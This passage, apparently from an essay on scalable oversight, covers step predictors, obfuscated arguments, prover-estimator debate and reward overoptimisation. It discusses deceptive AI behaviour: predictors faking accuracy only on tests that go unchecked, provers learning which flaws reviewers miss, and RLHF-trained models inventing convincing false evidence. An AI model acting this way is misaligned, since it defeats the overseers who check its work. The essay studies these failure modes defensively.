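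Training on human labels doesn't guarantee good results on harder material. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a small model on PRM800K and gave it proofs for problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. It accepted about 79% of them, although human graders had judged only about 30% correct. A step predictor with this fault would be overconfident about the arguments that reviewers find most difficult.

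Performance also drops outside mathematics. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, built a similar test from 3,595 solutions to problems in natural science, computer science and logic. Here are four of the models they tested, with ProcessBench for comparison:

| Model | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | Science and logic (LSR-Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
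| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM | 51.5 | 34.1 |

Gemini and GPT are general language models, and their scores here are for runs in which they reasoned at length. The Qwen model, a process reward model trained only on mathematics, scored nearly as high as GPT-5.5 on mathematics but far lower on other subjects. VersaPRM, which was also trained on other subjects, had a lower mathematics score than the Qwen model, but its score dropped much less outside mathematics.

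Sun and colleagues also found that on faulty solutions, the four best process reward models overlooked the first error in 53% of cases on average. The four best general models overlooked it in 27%, but in 29% they objected to a sound step before reaching the error. GPT-5.5, without extended reasoning, objected too early in 42% of cases. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers AI agents using software tools, language models instead gave too many positive labels. So developers can't just raise or lower every forecast by the same amount. They would have to check calibration separately for each kind of step.

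A model that is good at detecting errors could be bad at predicting whether people will accept a step. If it detects a subtle flaw that 95% of reviewers miss, it must still forecast a 0.95 probability of acceptance, so it has to model the reviewers as well as the subject.

### Predicting what a particular person will answer

Survey research has come closer to testing that ability. Some researchers build digital twins, which are models that answer new questions as one real person would. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which a language model receives either a person's past survey answers or a written profile based on them, then answers questions the researchers held back. A step predictor could use a person's earlier verdicts on steps as the past answers.

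*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a study whose twins reached a normalized accuracy of 0.83 on a large social survey when given an interview with the person, and 0.86 when also given survey answers. Twins given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, reached 0.74. Normalized accuracy is usually accuracy divided by the share of their own answers that people repeat. If people repeat 80% of their answers, 0.86 means about 69% of the twins' answers were right. The twins scored lower, at 0.66, on economic games, in which people make choices about money.

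Demographic facts could provide most of that accuracy, and critics doubt that adding detail helps much. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer descriptions of people don't make models faithful to individuals. The title refers to the average answer to a question, which can be a deceptively good guess. If 90% of reviewers accept each step in a test, a model that always predicts acceptance is right 90% of the time, but it can't tell any two reviewers apart. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes five distortions in digital twins.

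Predicting how a group will respond may be easier than predicting how an individual will. Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that language models can predict the results of social science experiments, according to the references in *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026). Group forecasts would be enough for a score function that only uses the share of trained reviewers who would accept a step. Barstad's suggestion of using predictions to identify people who are hard to talk into contradictions would require forecasts about individuals. Developers could avoid some of that difficulty by testing reviewers directly and then forecasting how those who did well would answer as a group.

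Predicting survey answers also differs greatly from predicting whether someone will accept a step. Survey questions often ask about opinions or habits that a person already has. A reviewer may spend an hour on one step, and the verdict can depend on whether they think of the case in which it fails. A digital twin could reproduce someone's politics perfectly and still fail to predict whether they would notice that a comparison fails for "not a number".

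### Testing forecasts about text that people should not read

The most important forecasts are about steps written by a very capable prover. Barstad does not want to show people everything such a system writes, because it might manipulate them. But if developers test forecasts only on safe text, they don't find out how accurate the predictor is on the text that worries them.

As a precaution, Barstad would hide steps from the operators by default. Early tests would use arguments written by people, and later ones could add AI-written steps with harmless-looking content, such as pure mathematics. Reviewers who read riskier material would live apart from society for a limited time, with no internet and very little contact with the people who run the AI. These precautions would let people test a wider range of steps, but some would remain off limits.

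For those, he proposes contests that he calls Bayes-games. Two AI systems compete in a zero-sum game to forecast the results of experiments, including what people will answer. Confident forecasts gain more when they are right and lose more when they are wrong, and the rules penalize overconfidence. Each system can also flag the forecasts by its rival that it considers worst. Suppose one of 1,000 forecasts is badly wrong. If the operators can test only 50, chosen at random, they have a 5% chance of finding it, but a rival that has spotted the error can direct them to it.

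In one version, the systems submit programs that make forecasts, and in another they state general rules from which anyone can derive predictions. These rules could also cover other data from the experiment, such as where a reviewer looked on the page. Barstad compares this to questioning a witness, since a false account has more chances to fail when it has to fit more facts.

None of this penalises a system for a bad forecast that nobody will ever check, so Barstad adds a reward for short, general programs. In his example, competitors write a program that calculates the area of a square. The organisers test it only on squares with sides between 3.2 and 4.77, and they give points for accuracy and for short code. One competitor wants the program to report an area of 43 for a square with sides of 10. That program needs an extra line for the exception, so it loses to a competent rival's program,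 which just multiplies the side by itself. Similarly, a predictor that was accurate on testable steps but deliberately wrong about others would need extra code to tell them apart.

Barstad says that this works only sometimes and that a reward for short code can even make a program fit the tests too narrowly. People's responses are certainly less regular than squares. Suppose all the testable steps are honest mathematics written by people. A short program that predicts acceptance for valid steps and rejection for invalid ones would do quite well. An accurate account of how people respond to skilled deception would take much more code and might improve the test results very little. The reward for brevity would then favour leaving out the part that the operators need most. It's also unclear how to apply the idea to a large neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned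 numbers and very little on the length of its source code.

In his notes, Barstad also suggests making cheating harder by having predictors share code with programs whose every output people can check, such as one that predicts what people say next in existing recordings. He compares cheating under this constraint to sabotaging a car that has to use the same parts as other, thoroughly tested vehicles. The shared code would have to do most of the predicting, though, because a competitor could hide a fault in the code that only the predictor uses.

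Barstad also suggests running several predictors with different designs and trusting a forecast only when they agree, which would catch errors peculiar to one system. The results from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues are a reason not to expect too much from this. Their four commercial models each mislabelled between about 20% and 28% of the 200 proofs in one test. If the errors were independent, we would expect all four to mislabel the same proof less than once in the whole set, but they all mislabelled the same 26 proofs. Some of those may be mistakes in the benchmark, since the researchers' audit found doubtful labels, and three of the four models come from one company. But predictors trained on much the same human writing could easily share a false belief about people.

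In the December post, the imaginary friend asks whether the AI systems could guess which experiments nobody will run and stop trying to be accurate on those. Barstad accepts that they might be able to guess this, perhaps with high confidence. That is a serious concession, because a system that wanted to mislead the operators could then predict honestly when a test was likely and give whatever false predictions it chose when one was not.

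In reply, he proposes studying how predictors behave when the tested range changes. The operators would normally tell the systems which experiments they might run. Sometimes they would claim a wider range than the real one, without awarding points, and sometimes they would make the range smaller than necessary. If the forecasts changed, the operators would know that the predictors were fitting the tests. For example, they could reward only forecasts about steps in arithmetic, then compare the same predictors' forecasts about ordinary code with programmers' real verdicts.

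Developers could run that experiment today to see how well a predictor trained on one kind of step handles another. Success would be encouraging, but every such test has to use steps that people can safely read. A system that can recognise those steps could pass every test and still give false predictions about steps that people can't safely read.

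## How do judgements of steps become a score for the whole argument?

Even if the forecasts of reviewers' answers are perfect, the score function still has to combine them into one number. An argument about a large program might have 50,000 steps, with forecasts for many reviewers and several questions about each step. Barstad expected the calculation to be complex and did not write it out, but he listed what it could take into account and sketched a way to combine the results.

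### What goes into the score

The score would depend mainly on whether reviewers are likely to accept each step, how confident they would be, and how confident the predictor is in its forecast. The simplest rule in *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* is a threshold, which counts a step only if reviewers would be very sure of it. Barstad didn't think a threshold would stop provers from arguing for false conclusions, but he hoped it would make doing so harder.

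Reviewers who are hard to talk into contradictions would get extra weight, unless they avoid contradictions by always answering "I don't know". The score doesn't need to reflect what the average person, or the average Harvard student, thinks. Some faulty steps will fool even the best reviewers, so the score function could also compare groups. Suppose 97% of ordinary reviewers would accept a step but only 90% of careful ones would. The careful reviewers may have noticed a mistake that the others missed, or they may know of an exception that doesn't matter in this case. Only experiments could show which explanation is more common.

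The forecasts could also be about reviewers working under good conditions. Barstad suggests giving people one step at a time so they don't tire, setting a minimum time for thought, and reminding them of common mistakes with that kind of step.

Meta-questions would also cover how the steps fit together, such as whether a given statement is a step's conclusion. If it isn't, the network has a bad link even if every step looks reasonable. A program could measure other features, such as a step's length, its vocabulary, or how deeply its clauses are nested, without predicting anyone's answer.

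Finally, the score would depend on the shape of the network. Barstad would count the assumptions, look for long chains in which an error could go unnoticed, and check whether several routes lead to the conclusion. He compares a network without alternative routes to a building that falls down when someone removes a few pillars.

Simple ways of combining these inputs, such as averaging them or taking the lowest, give misleading scores. Suppose an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps, and 999 of them have a 0.999 chance of being right while the last has a 0.05 chance. The average is 0.998, although the argument is almost certainly unsound. The lowest value is 0.05, which reflects the bad step. But the lowest value doesn't account for the number of steps. It is 0.99 for an argument with twenty steps at 0.99 and also for one with a thousand, even though the longer argument has almost no chance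 of being free of errors.

### Simulating which steps survive

Barstad's suggestion accounts for the number of steps and their arrangement. The score function first gives each step a chance of being wrong and estimates which errors are likely to occur together. It then tests the argument many times in a Monte Carlo simulation. In each round, it picks the wrong steps at random according to those chances, removes them, and checks whether the remaining steps still lead from the assumptions to the conclusion. If they do in 9,600 of 10,000 rounds, the conclusion gets a score of 0.96.

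For very regular networks, a calculator is enough. These results assume that errors are independent, so that one step being wrong makes no other step more or less likely to be wrong:

| Network | Calculation | Chance that the conclusion is supported |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, all needed, each 0.99 | 0.99^20 | 0.818 |
| 1,000 steps, all needed, each 0.999 | 0.999^1000 | 0.368 |
| Two separate routes of 20 steps, each step 0.99 | 1 − (1 − 0.818)² | 0.967 |
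| Two routes of 20 steps with one step in common, each step 0.99 | 0.99 × (1 − (1 − 0.99^19)²) | 0.960 |

The thousand-step argument is more likely to fail than to succeed, even though its steps are wrong only a tenth as often as those in the first row. For the whole argument to reach 0.99, each step would need a 0.99999 chance of being right. Confirming that steps are that reliable would take a very long time. If one step in 100,000 were wrong, people who checked 300,000 steps would still have a 5% chance of finding no errors, and at half an hour per step the checking would take 150,000 hours.

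A second route raises the result a great deal, and having the routes share one good step lowers it only slightly. But a weak shared step limits everything that depends on it. If the shared step in the last row had only a 0.8 chance of being right, the result would be 0.776, and adding more routes through that step could never raise it above 0.8.

Errors in real arguments are often not independent. In Barstad's example, two steps make the same inference in slightly different words, so a mistake in one suggests a mistake in the other. Within a single chain, this makes the argument more likely to be right than if errors were independent. If the thousand steps apply only ten rules, and each rule has a 0.999 chance of being right everywhere and is otherwise wrong everywhere, the chance that every step is right rises from 0.368 to 0.990.

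Dependence between routes can instead lower the chance that at least one of them holds. If the second twenty-step route is just the first one reworded, the chance is 0.818 instead of 0.967. It drops to 0.80 if each step always fails together with its counterpart in the other route, but no two of these twenty pairs ever fail at the same time. Each pair then fails 1% of the time, so both routes fail 20% of the time. A score function that treated the routes as independent would still give 0.967. Anyone using this method therefore needs a good model of which errors occur together, and the prover has a reason to make its second route look more independent than it is.

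The method also needs each step's chance of being valid, but a step predictor forecasts whether reviewers will accept the step. Suppose reviewers accept 99% of valid steps. In arguments by an honest mathematician, 2% of steps are faulty, and reviewers accept 30% of those. About 0.6% of accepted steps are then faulty, so an argument of twenty accepted steps has a 0.88 chance of being sound. Now suppose a prover has learned what people overlook, so that 20% of its steps are faulty and reviewers accept 90% of those. About 18.5% of accepted steps are then faulty, and the chance that a twenty-step argument is sound drops below 0.02, even though reviewers accept between 97% and 98% of all steps in both cases.

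A score function can't convert acceptance into a measure of validity without estimates of how often this particular prover offers faulty steps and how often people accept them. Developers could plant errors in arguments and measure how often people accept them, but people may respond differently to the errors the prover chooses.

### An error that nobody can locate

Some arguments are hard to score even when every step has an accurate probability of being valid. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued over physics problems in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. Both debaters might know that the conclusion was wrong, but the honest one could only reply that each step had a small chance of being the bad one. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

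One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two unknown primes. A computer can quickly prove that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can argue that it has none by making two claims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. If the debater picks X well, the two claims look equally plausible. The opponent knows that at least one of them is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. The dishonest debater can then keep splitting each range.

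Barnes and Christiano thought this example might not fool a judge, because factoring is known to be hard, so failing to find an error is weak evidence that there isn't one. The physics arguments worried them more, since they could find no feature that distinguished the dishonest ones from honest ones. But they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the errors, so it isn't clear how hard those were to find.

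They also used logic to construct arguments for a false claim F in which the wrong step is hard to find. The construction uses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues for F in two steps, "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first step is wrong. If A is true, the second step is wrong, because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. So exactly one step is wrong, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The same method then splits each step into two more. After ten rounds the argument has 1,024 steps, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

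A well-informed judge would correctly give each of these steps about a 0.999 chance of being right. If the score function treats the errors as independent, the argument scores 0.368, the same as the honest thousand-step argument in the table. But the real chance that every step is right is zero, because exactly one is wrong. If one shared doubt made the steps all right or all wrong together, the chance would be 0.999. Each step has the same probability in all three cases. The simulation would give the right answer for the obfuscated argument only if its inputs included the fact that exactly one step is wrong, which already implies that the argument fails.

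Barstad's scheme partly protects against this, because the prover must write out the whole argument and the predictor examines every step. Barnes and Christiano similarly argue that if debaters have room to write out their entire proofs, a model trained to imitate a human can check each step for flaws. This works when the smallest steps are so simple that the model can judge them with near certainty. For RSA-2048, the smallest steps would be single divisions, and the prover would need more than 10^300 of them. The prover would have to leave large claims unsupported, so a strict score function would give the argument a score of zero.

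Honest arguments of that size would also score nothing. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could establish the truth of an enormous argument by exploring only small parts of it. They concluded that people may only be able to trust arguments that are small enough to search for errors, or so robust that only many errors could overturn them. They also believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

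The predictor may not be precise enough even for arguments that someone could write out. Two of Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments had around 30 statements each when less than half written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final statement was whether its probability was 96% or nearly 100%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. A predictor with errors of two or three percentage points would have the same difficulty.

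### Letting one side say "I don't know where the error is"

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a debate in which the honest side can win without finding the error. One AI, the prover, defends an answer by breaking it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover says whether a claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is. The prover gets a small reward that is larger on average the more the estimator agrees with it.
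2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the original claim and compares the result with the estimator's earlier figure. The prover gains if the figure was off in the direction it predicted, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
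5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim. In the last round, a human verdict replaces the comparison with new probabilities.

Suppose the estimator assigns a claim a probability of 0.9 and the prover challenges this as too high. The prover offers two subclaims that must both be true, and the estimator assigns a probability of 0.6 that they are. The estimates are inconsistent by 0.3, so the prover gains 0.3 times the weight of that round, and the estimator loses the same amount.

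Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each subclaim a probability of 0.9, specify that exactly one is false, and keep its probability for the main claim at zero. Whichever subclaim the prover picks will be true nine times out of ten, as the estimator forecast, so the prover gains nothing on average. In the physics debates, the honest side was in trouble because it couldn't point to the error. Here the estimator doesn't need to, because the prover has to point to an error in the estimator's probabilities and can't.

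An honest prover has to be able to beat a dishonest estimator too. If the estimator denies a true claim, it must eventually contradict either itself or the human judge. The weights increase each round so that the prover gains more when this happens than it lost earlier.

This fails if the estimator can spread a big lie across many subclaims so that the error in each is too small to matter, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of getting the wrong answer, the main claim has at most a ρ × ε chance, however the errors are correlated. An argument with a smaller ρ is more robust to errors in its subclaims.

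Their example is a claim that most studies of a drug show it works. If 200 of 300 studies are favourable, 50 of those would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If 50 favourable studies, chosen at random, are always wrong, each has a one in four chance of being wrong but the claim fails every time, so ρ is 4. In a proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000, because if exactly one step, chosen at random, is always wrong, each step has only a 0.001 chance of being wrong but the proof fails every time. By this definition, a second route doesn't help either, because the paired errors described earlier make ρ 20 for two twenty-step routes, the same as for one.

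The main theorem shows that a prover can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, where *d* is the number of levels of subclaims. It also shows that, for any prover, some estimator limits the average reward to that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error term. This estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not vastly more. A prover therefore does best by answering correctly. The limit also applies to unstable arguments, so the protocol does not reward false claims, though it may reject a true claim that has no stable argument.

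The mathematics also shows that this helps little with ordinary proofs. Developers need to run on the order of ρ^*d* debates before the reward gives a useful training signal. Splitting a thousand-step proof in half about ten times gives ρ = 2 at each level, so they would need on the order of 2^10 debates, or roughly one for every step in the proof. The bound on the estimator's size also grows very fast with the number of subclaims per round, because it contains a factor that is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

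The theorem's guarantee applies to a working system only if the final human verdict is right and the prover and estimator have similar knowledge. A much stronger prover could make misleading arguments that the estimator can't detect. The guarantee also concerns averages over many questions, so the verdict in any one debate could still be wrong. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by constructing one with a procedure that needs the true answers, but training must still find one. An earlier version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected.

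Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the work, Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol did not solve the original examples, where the difficulty was telling long honest arguments from long dishonest ones. Irving agreed that the problem remained open and hoped for more experiments with people.

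This result is mixed for Barstad's scheme, because proof-like arguments about code tend to need every step, which makes them unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that it might be possible to have a computer check the mathematical claims in Lean and to use debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. Barstad could divide a network in the same way. The scheme's score function would also be better if it used joint probabilities, as the estimator does, because a separate number for each step can't represent the fact that exactly one step is wrong.

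*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the same stability condition, which mathematicians already knew as fractional block sensitivity. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the concern that honest debaters can still reveal information in the transcript that they should not.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator, using questions about long reading passages. The estimator's forecasts did not reliably improve, the prover barely changed its behaviour, and its subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the theory and the way models learn, but they also list the size of their models among the likely causes. The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and in a sample debate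 the estimator stayed near 0.5 even though it had access to the passage. The experiment also didn't include any deliberately obfuscated arguments. It shows that the protocol is hard to train with weak models, but leaves open whether it would work with strong ones.

### Requiring every step to pass

A score function can also reject any argument with a bad step, without using probabilities. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, built a system that works this way. One AI answers a question, and a second rewrites the answer as a series of lists, each stating what the argument has established so far and what remains to be found. Every step changes the list and gives one kind of reason for the change: a citation, a computation, or a fact stated in the problem. Other AI models then judge whether the reason justifies the entire change. For example, if a step divides both sides of an equation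 by *x*, an earlier list must include the fact that *x* is not zero.

One rejected step blocks the answer, unless a further check finds that the objection is pedantic or that a standard convention resolves it. The system can also try to repair the argument or find a new answer. If that fails, it declines to answer.

Theoria's judges assess whether a step is valid rather than predict whether people would accept it, so the results are not evidence of how well step predictors would work. The results do show what can happen when a system divides arguments into explicit steps and requires every step to pass.

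Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 expert-level problems. It certified 105 answers, and 96 of them (91.4%) matched the answer key. The AI that wrote the answers was right on 83.8% of all the problems, so the certified answers were right more often than the full set. But a much simpler method did equally well. Two other AI judges read each solution as a whole and gave it a confidence score. The 105 answers with the highest scores were right 92.4% of the time for one judge and 93.3% for the other.

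Theoria also declined 58 of the 155 answers that were correct. A rule that every step must pass tends to decline correct answers, because each step is another chance for a false alarm. If judges wrongly rejected 2% of sound steps, a sound argument of twenty steps would pass 67% of the time.

The step-by-step method looked better at catching planted errors. Saldivar and Slivinski used 95 proofs in subjects from algebra to economics, each with one error, and compared Theoria's method with a single judge that read the whole proof. Both used the same AI model:

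| Planted error | Caught step by step | Caught by reading the whole proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 29 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| All errors | 90 of 95 (94.7%) | 79 of 95 (83.2%) |

Nearly all of the advantage comes from hidden premises. This is encouraging for Barstad, because the human judges in Ought's experiment mostly failed by overlooking missing evidence, and a format that makes every change visible might help people as well as AI judges. On the expert problems, the two methods tended to make different mistakes. When at least two of the three judging systems had to approve an answer, 109 answers were certified, with a precision of 93.6%. The gain is small, but it suggests that including a predicted verdict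 on the whole argument could improve a score function, at least when the argument is short enough for someone to read.

Each planted error was in a definite place where a judge could spot it, and Saldivar and Slivinski did not test the system against a prover that had learned to fool its judges. They also acknowledge that a term could change its meaning over several steps without any one step looking wrong. The sorting argument that uses "larger" in two senses could pass for this reason.

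## What happens when an AI searches for arguments that score well?

Researchers planted the errors in Theoria's 95 test proofs, but a prover in training produces its own errors, and training keeps the ones that score well. A score that is accurate on ordinary arguments can therefore become unreliable.

Suppose 90% of the steps in ordinary arguments are valid, and people accept 98% of valid steps and 10% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 steps, they accept 882 valid ones and 10 invalid ones, so an accepted step is valid with probability 882/892, or 0.989. Now suppose a prover searches for steps that people accept, and half of the steps it produces are invalid. People still accept 98% of the valid steps, but they now accept 60% of the invalid ones. Out of 1,000 steps, they accept 490 valid ones and 300 invalid ones, and the probability drops to 490/790, or 0.62.

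People are as careful as they were before. They would still reject 90% of ordinary mistakes, but the prover has stopped making ordinary mistakes.

A prover can get a flawed step accepted without intending to deceive. Suppose the operators ask for a step that supports a false claim, and one draft in 1,000 has a flaw that the score function misses. A prover that writes a single draft will almost certainly fail to get it accepted. If it writes 1,000 drafts and submits the one with the highest score, it has a 63% chance of getting a flawed step through, and with 5,000 drafts the chance is over 99%. Yet developers who tested the score function on 200 random drafts would have an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong. Reinforcement learning can go further than picking from drafts, because it changes the prover to produce successful flaws more often in everything it writes.

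### Wrong forecasts and wrong verdicts

In Barstad's scheme, a step predictor estimates whether people would accept each step of an argument. The 300 invalid steps could pass because the predictor is wrong and people would reject most of them, or because people would accept them too.

Operators can distinguish the two cases with a spot check, if they are willing to show people what the prover wrote. If people would still reject 90% of the 300 invalid steps, they will reject about a third of the 790 steps that the predictor passed, and the operators will notice after checking a handful. If people would accept all 300, their verdicts will match the forecasts, and the operators will find nothing wrong.

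The remedies differ as well:

| Remedy | If the predictor is wrong about people | If people are wrong about the step |
|---|---|---|
| Collect verdicts on the current prover's steps and retrain the predictor | Helps | Does not help, and may do harm |
| Trust forecasts only when several predictors agree | Helps unless they share the error | Does not help |
| Limit how hard the prover searches | Helps | Helps, but may also give weaker arguments |
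| Train on claims whose truth is already known | Helps only indirectly | Helps, if the lesson carries over to other claims |
| Give reviewers more time, or restrict the form of steps | Helps only if it makes people easier to predict | May help |

Retraining the predictor may do harm because a better predictor learns more precisely which flaws people overlook, and a prover trained against it can learn the same thing.

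### How much searching a learned score can withstand

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is an early measurement of the problem. It used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, rather than people, as the "gold" judge and treated that model's scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons between outputs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating *n* outputs and keeping the one the smaller model scored highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

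For picking the best of *n*, the change in the gold score followed the formula

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the chosen outputs have moved from what the language model ordinarily writes. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gain is largest when *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it with *n* up to 60,000.

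The reward model must have had errors more damaging than random noise to cause the fall, such as errors that are largest where its scores are highest. If its score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the highest-scoring outputs would be worse than they looked, but still better on average than lower-scoring ones.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that more training data helps, but very slowly. The experiments used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain from optimisation grew roughly with the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, provided that the optimised model could move far enough from its starting point to use them. Increasing *M* from a thousand to a million doubles log *M*, which by this rule raises the achievable gain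 by only about 41%. Optimising harder than the data supports risks making the outputs worse.

A model can supply comparisons quickly, but Barstad's human reviewers may spend an hour on a step, and at that rate a million verdicts would take about 500 years of full-time work. He could use shorter reviews or easier steps, and a step predictor may not follow the same law as a reward model trained on comparisons. Still, it seems unlikely that developers could make the predictor safe against unlimited search just by collecting more verdicts.

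### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

The gold judge was right by definition, so these experiments could only show a reward model failing to match its judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on real people. They trained small language models either to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, or to write a program. The researchers knew the correct answers and had extensive tests for the programs, but in the main experiments they used other rewards meant to resemble human approval.

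They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose sharply after training:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
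| Questions, model of general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but those outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The trained models argued more coherently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the tests the students wrote. The students put in slightly more effort than they had with the untrained model's programs but still made more mistakes.

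The programming result is the most worrying for Barstad. The researchers chose the two simple tests because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. This crude reward correlated at 0.59 with people's ratings, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between one person's ratings and another's. So a predictor can forecast a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict does, and a model trained to score well on it can still learn to fool both the predictor and the person.

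When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct outputs and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This supports training on claims with known answers. The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs by examining the model's internal activity. That method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these programs.

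The judges in these experiments had to assess whole outputs in a few minutes. A reviewer with an hour for one step should notice more, but nobody knows how much of the effect would remain.

### Training a prover to be easy to check

Known answers can also help train a prover whose work people find easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged them. Each round of training had two parts:

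1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier provers.
2. The prover received an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It earned rewards for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in the helpful role and of incorrect solutions in the sneaky role.

After each round, the sneaky prover's best attempts went into the verifier's training data, so the prover had to keep finding new ways to fool the verifier. The verifier generally became harder to fool over the rounds.

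In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. People made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer as on solutions from a less optimised model. Solutions from the helpful prover became easier to judge during training, and ended up about as easy as those from the original model. However, the helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone. Some of this loss of accuracy may be avoidable, since a system could solve the problem in one text and write the explanation in another.

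People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it is plausible because the remaining mistakes were subtler. A sneaky prover could therefore supply difficult test steps for reviewers and predictors in Barstad's scheme.

The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a ten-thousandth was probably too weak to check the work. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the researchers suspected that the prover could anticipate the verifier's mistakes too easily. If they are right, a copy of the prover would be a poor step predictor.

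In another version, the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only by the verifier's score, like the prover in Barstad's scheme. The researchers trained it until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, added its solutions to the verifier's training data, and started again. The prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds. But people did not become noticeably better at judging its solutions, although that finding also comes from a flawed pilot. Making a verifier robust may not be enough to make arguments clear to people.

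All of these versions used known answers to train the verifier. The claims Barstad cares most about have no known answers, so his scheme would have to train on claims that do and rely on the habit of clear argument carrying over. Kirchner and colleagues used one set of fairly easy problems and did not test whether the habit carries over.

### Proof writers trained against learned graders

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, later trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language for much harder mathematics, and rewarded it with scores from a learned grader. Mathematical experts had given each proof in an initial set a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. The grader learned to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score.

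The grader could still earn full marks by predicting the right score while inventing the faults. To prevent this, the researchers trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. With this checker in the reward, the average quality of the grader's reports on a validation set rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the checker itself, and the grader's scores remained as accurate as before.

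As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and labelling by hand became slower. So the researchers had the grader examine each new proof many times and used the checker to confirm any faults. A proof with enough confirmed faults received a low label, and a proof with none received a 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels completely replaced human ones, and they agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

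For the hardest problems, the system wrote and revised many proofs in search of one that passed 64 separate checks. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

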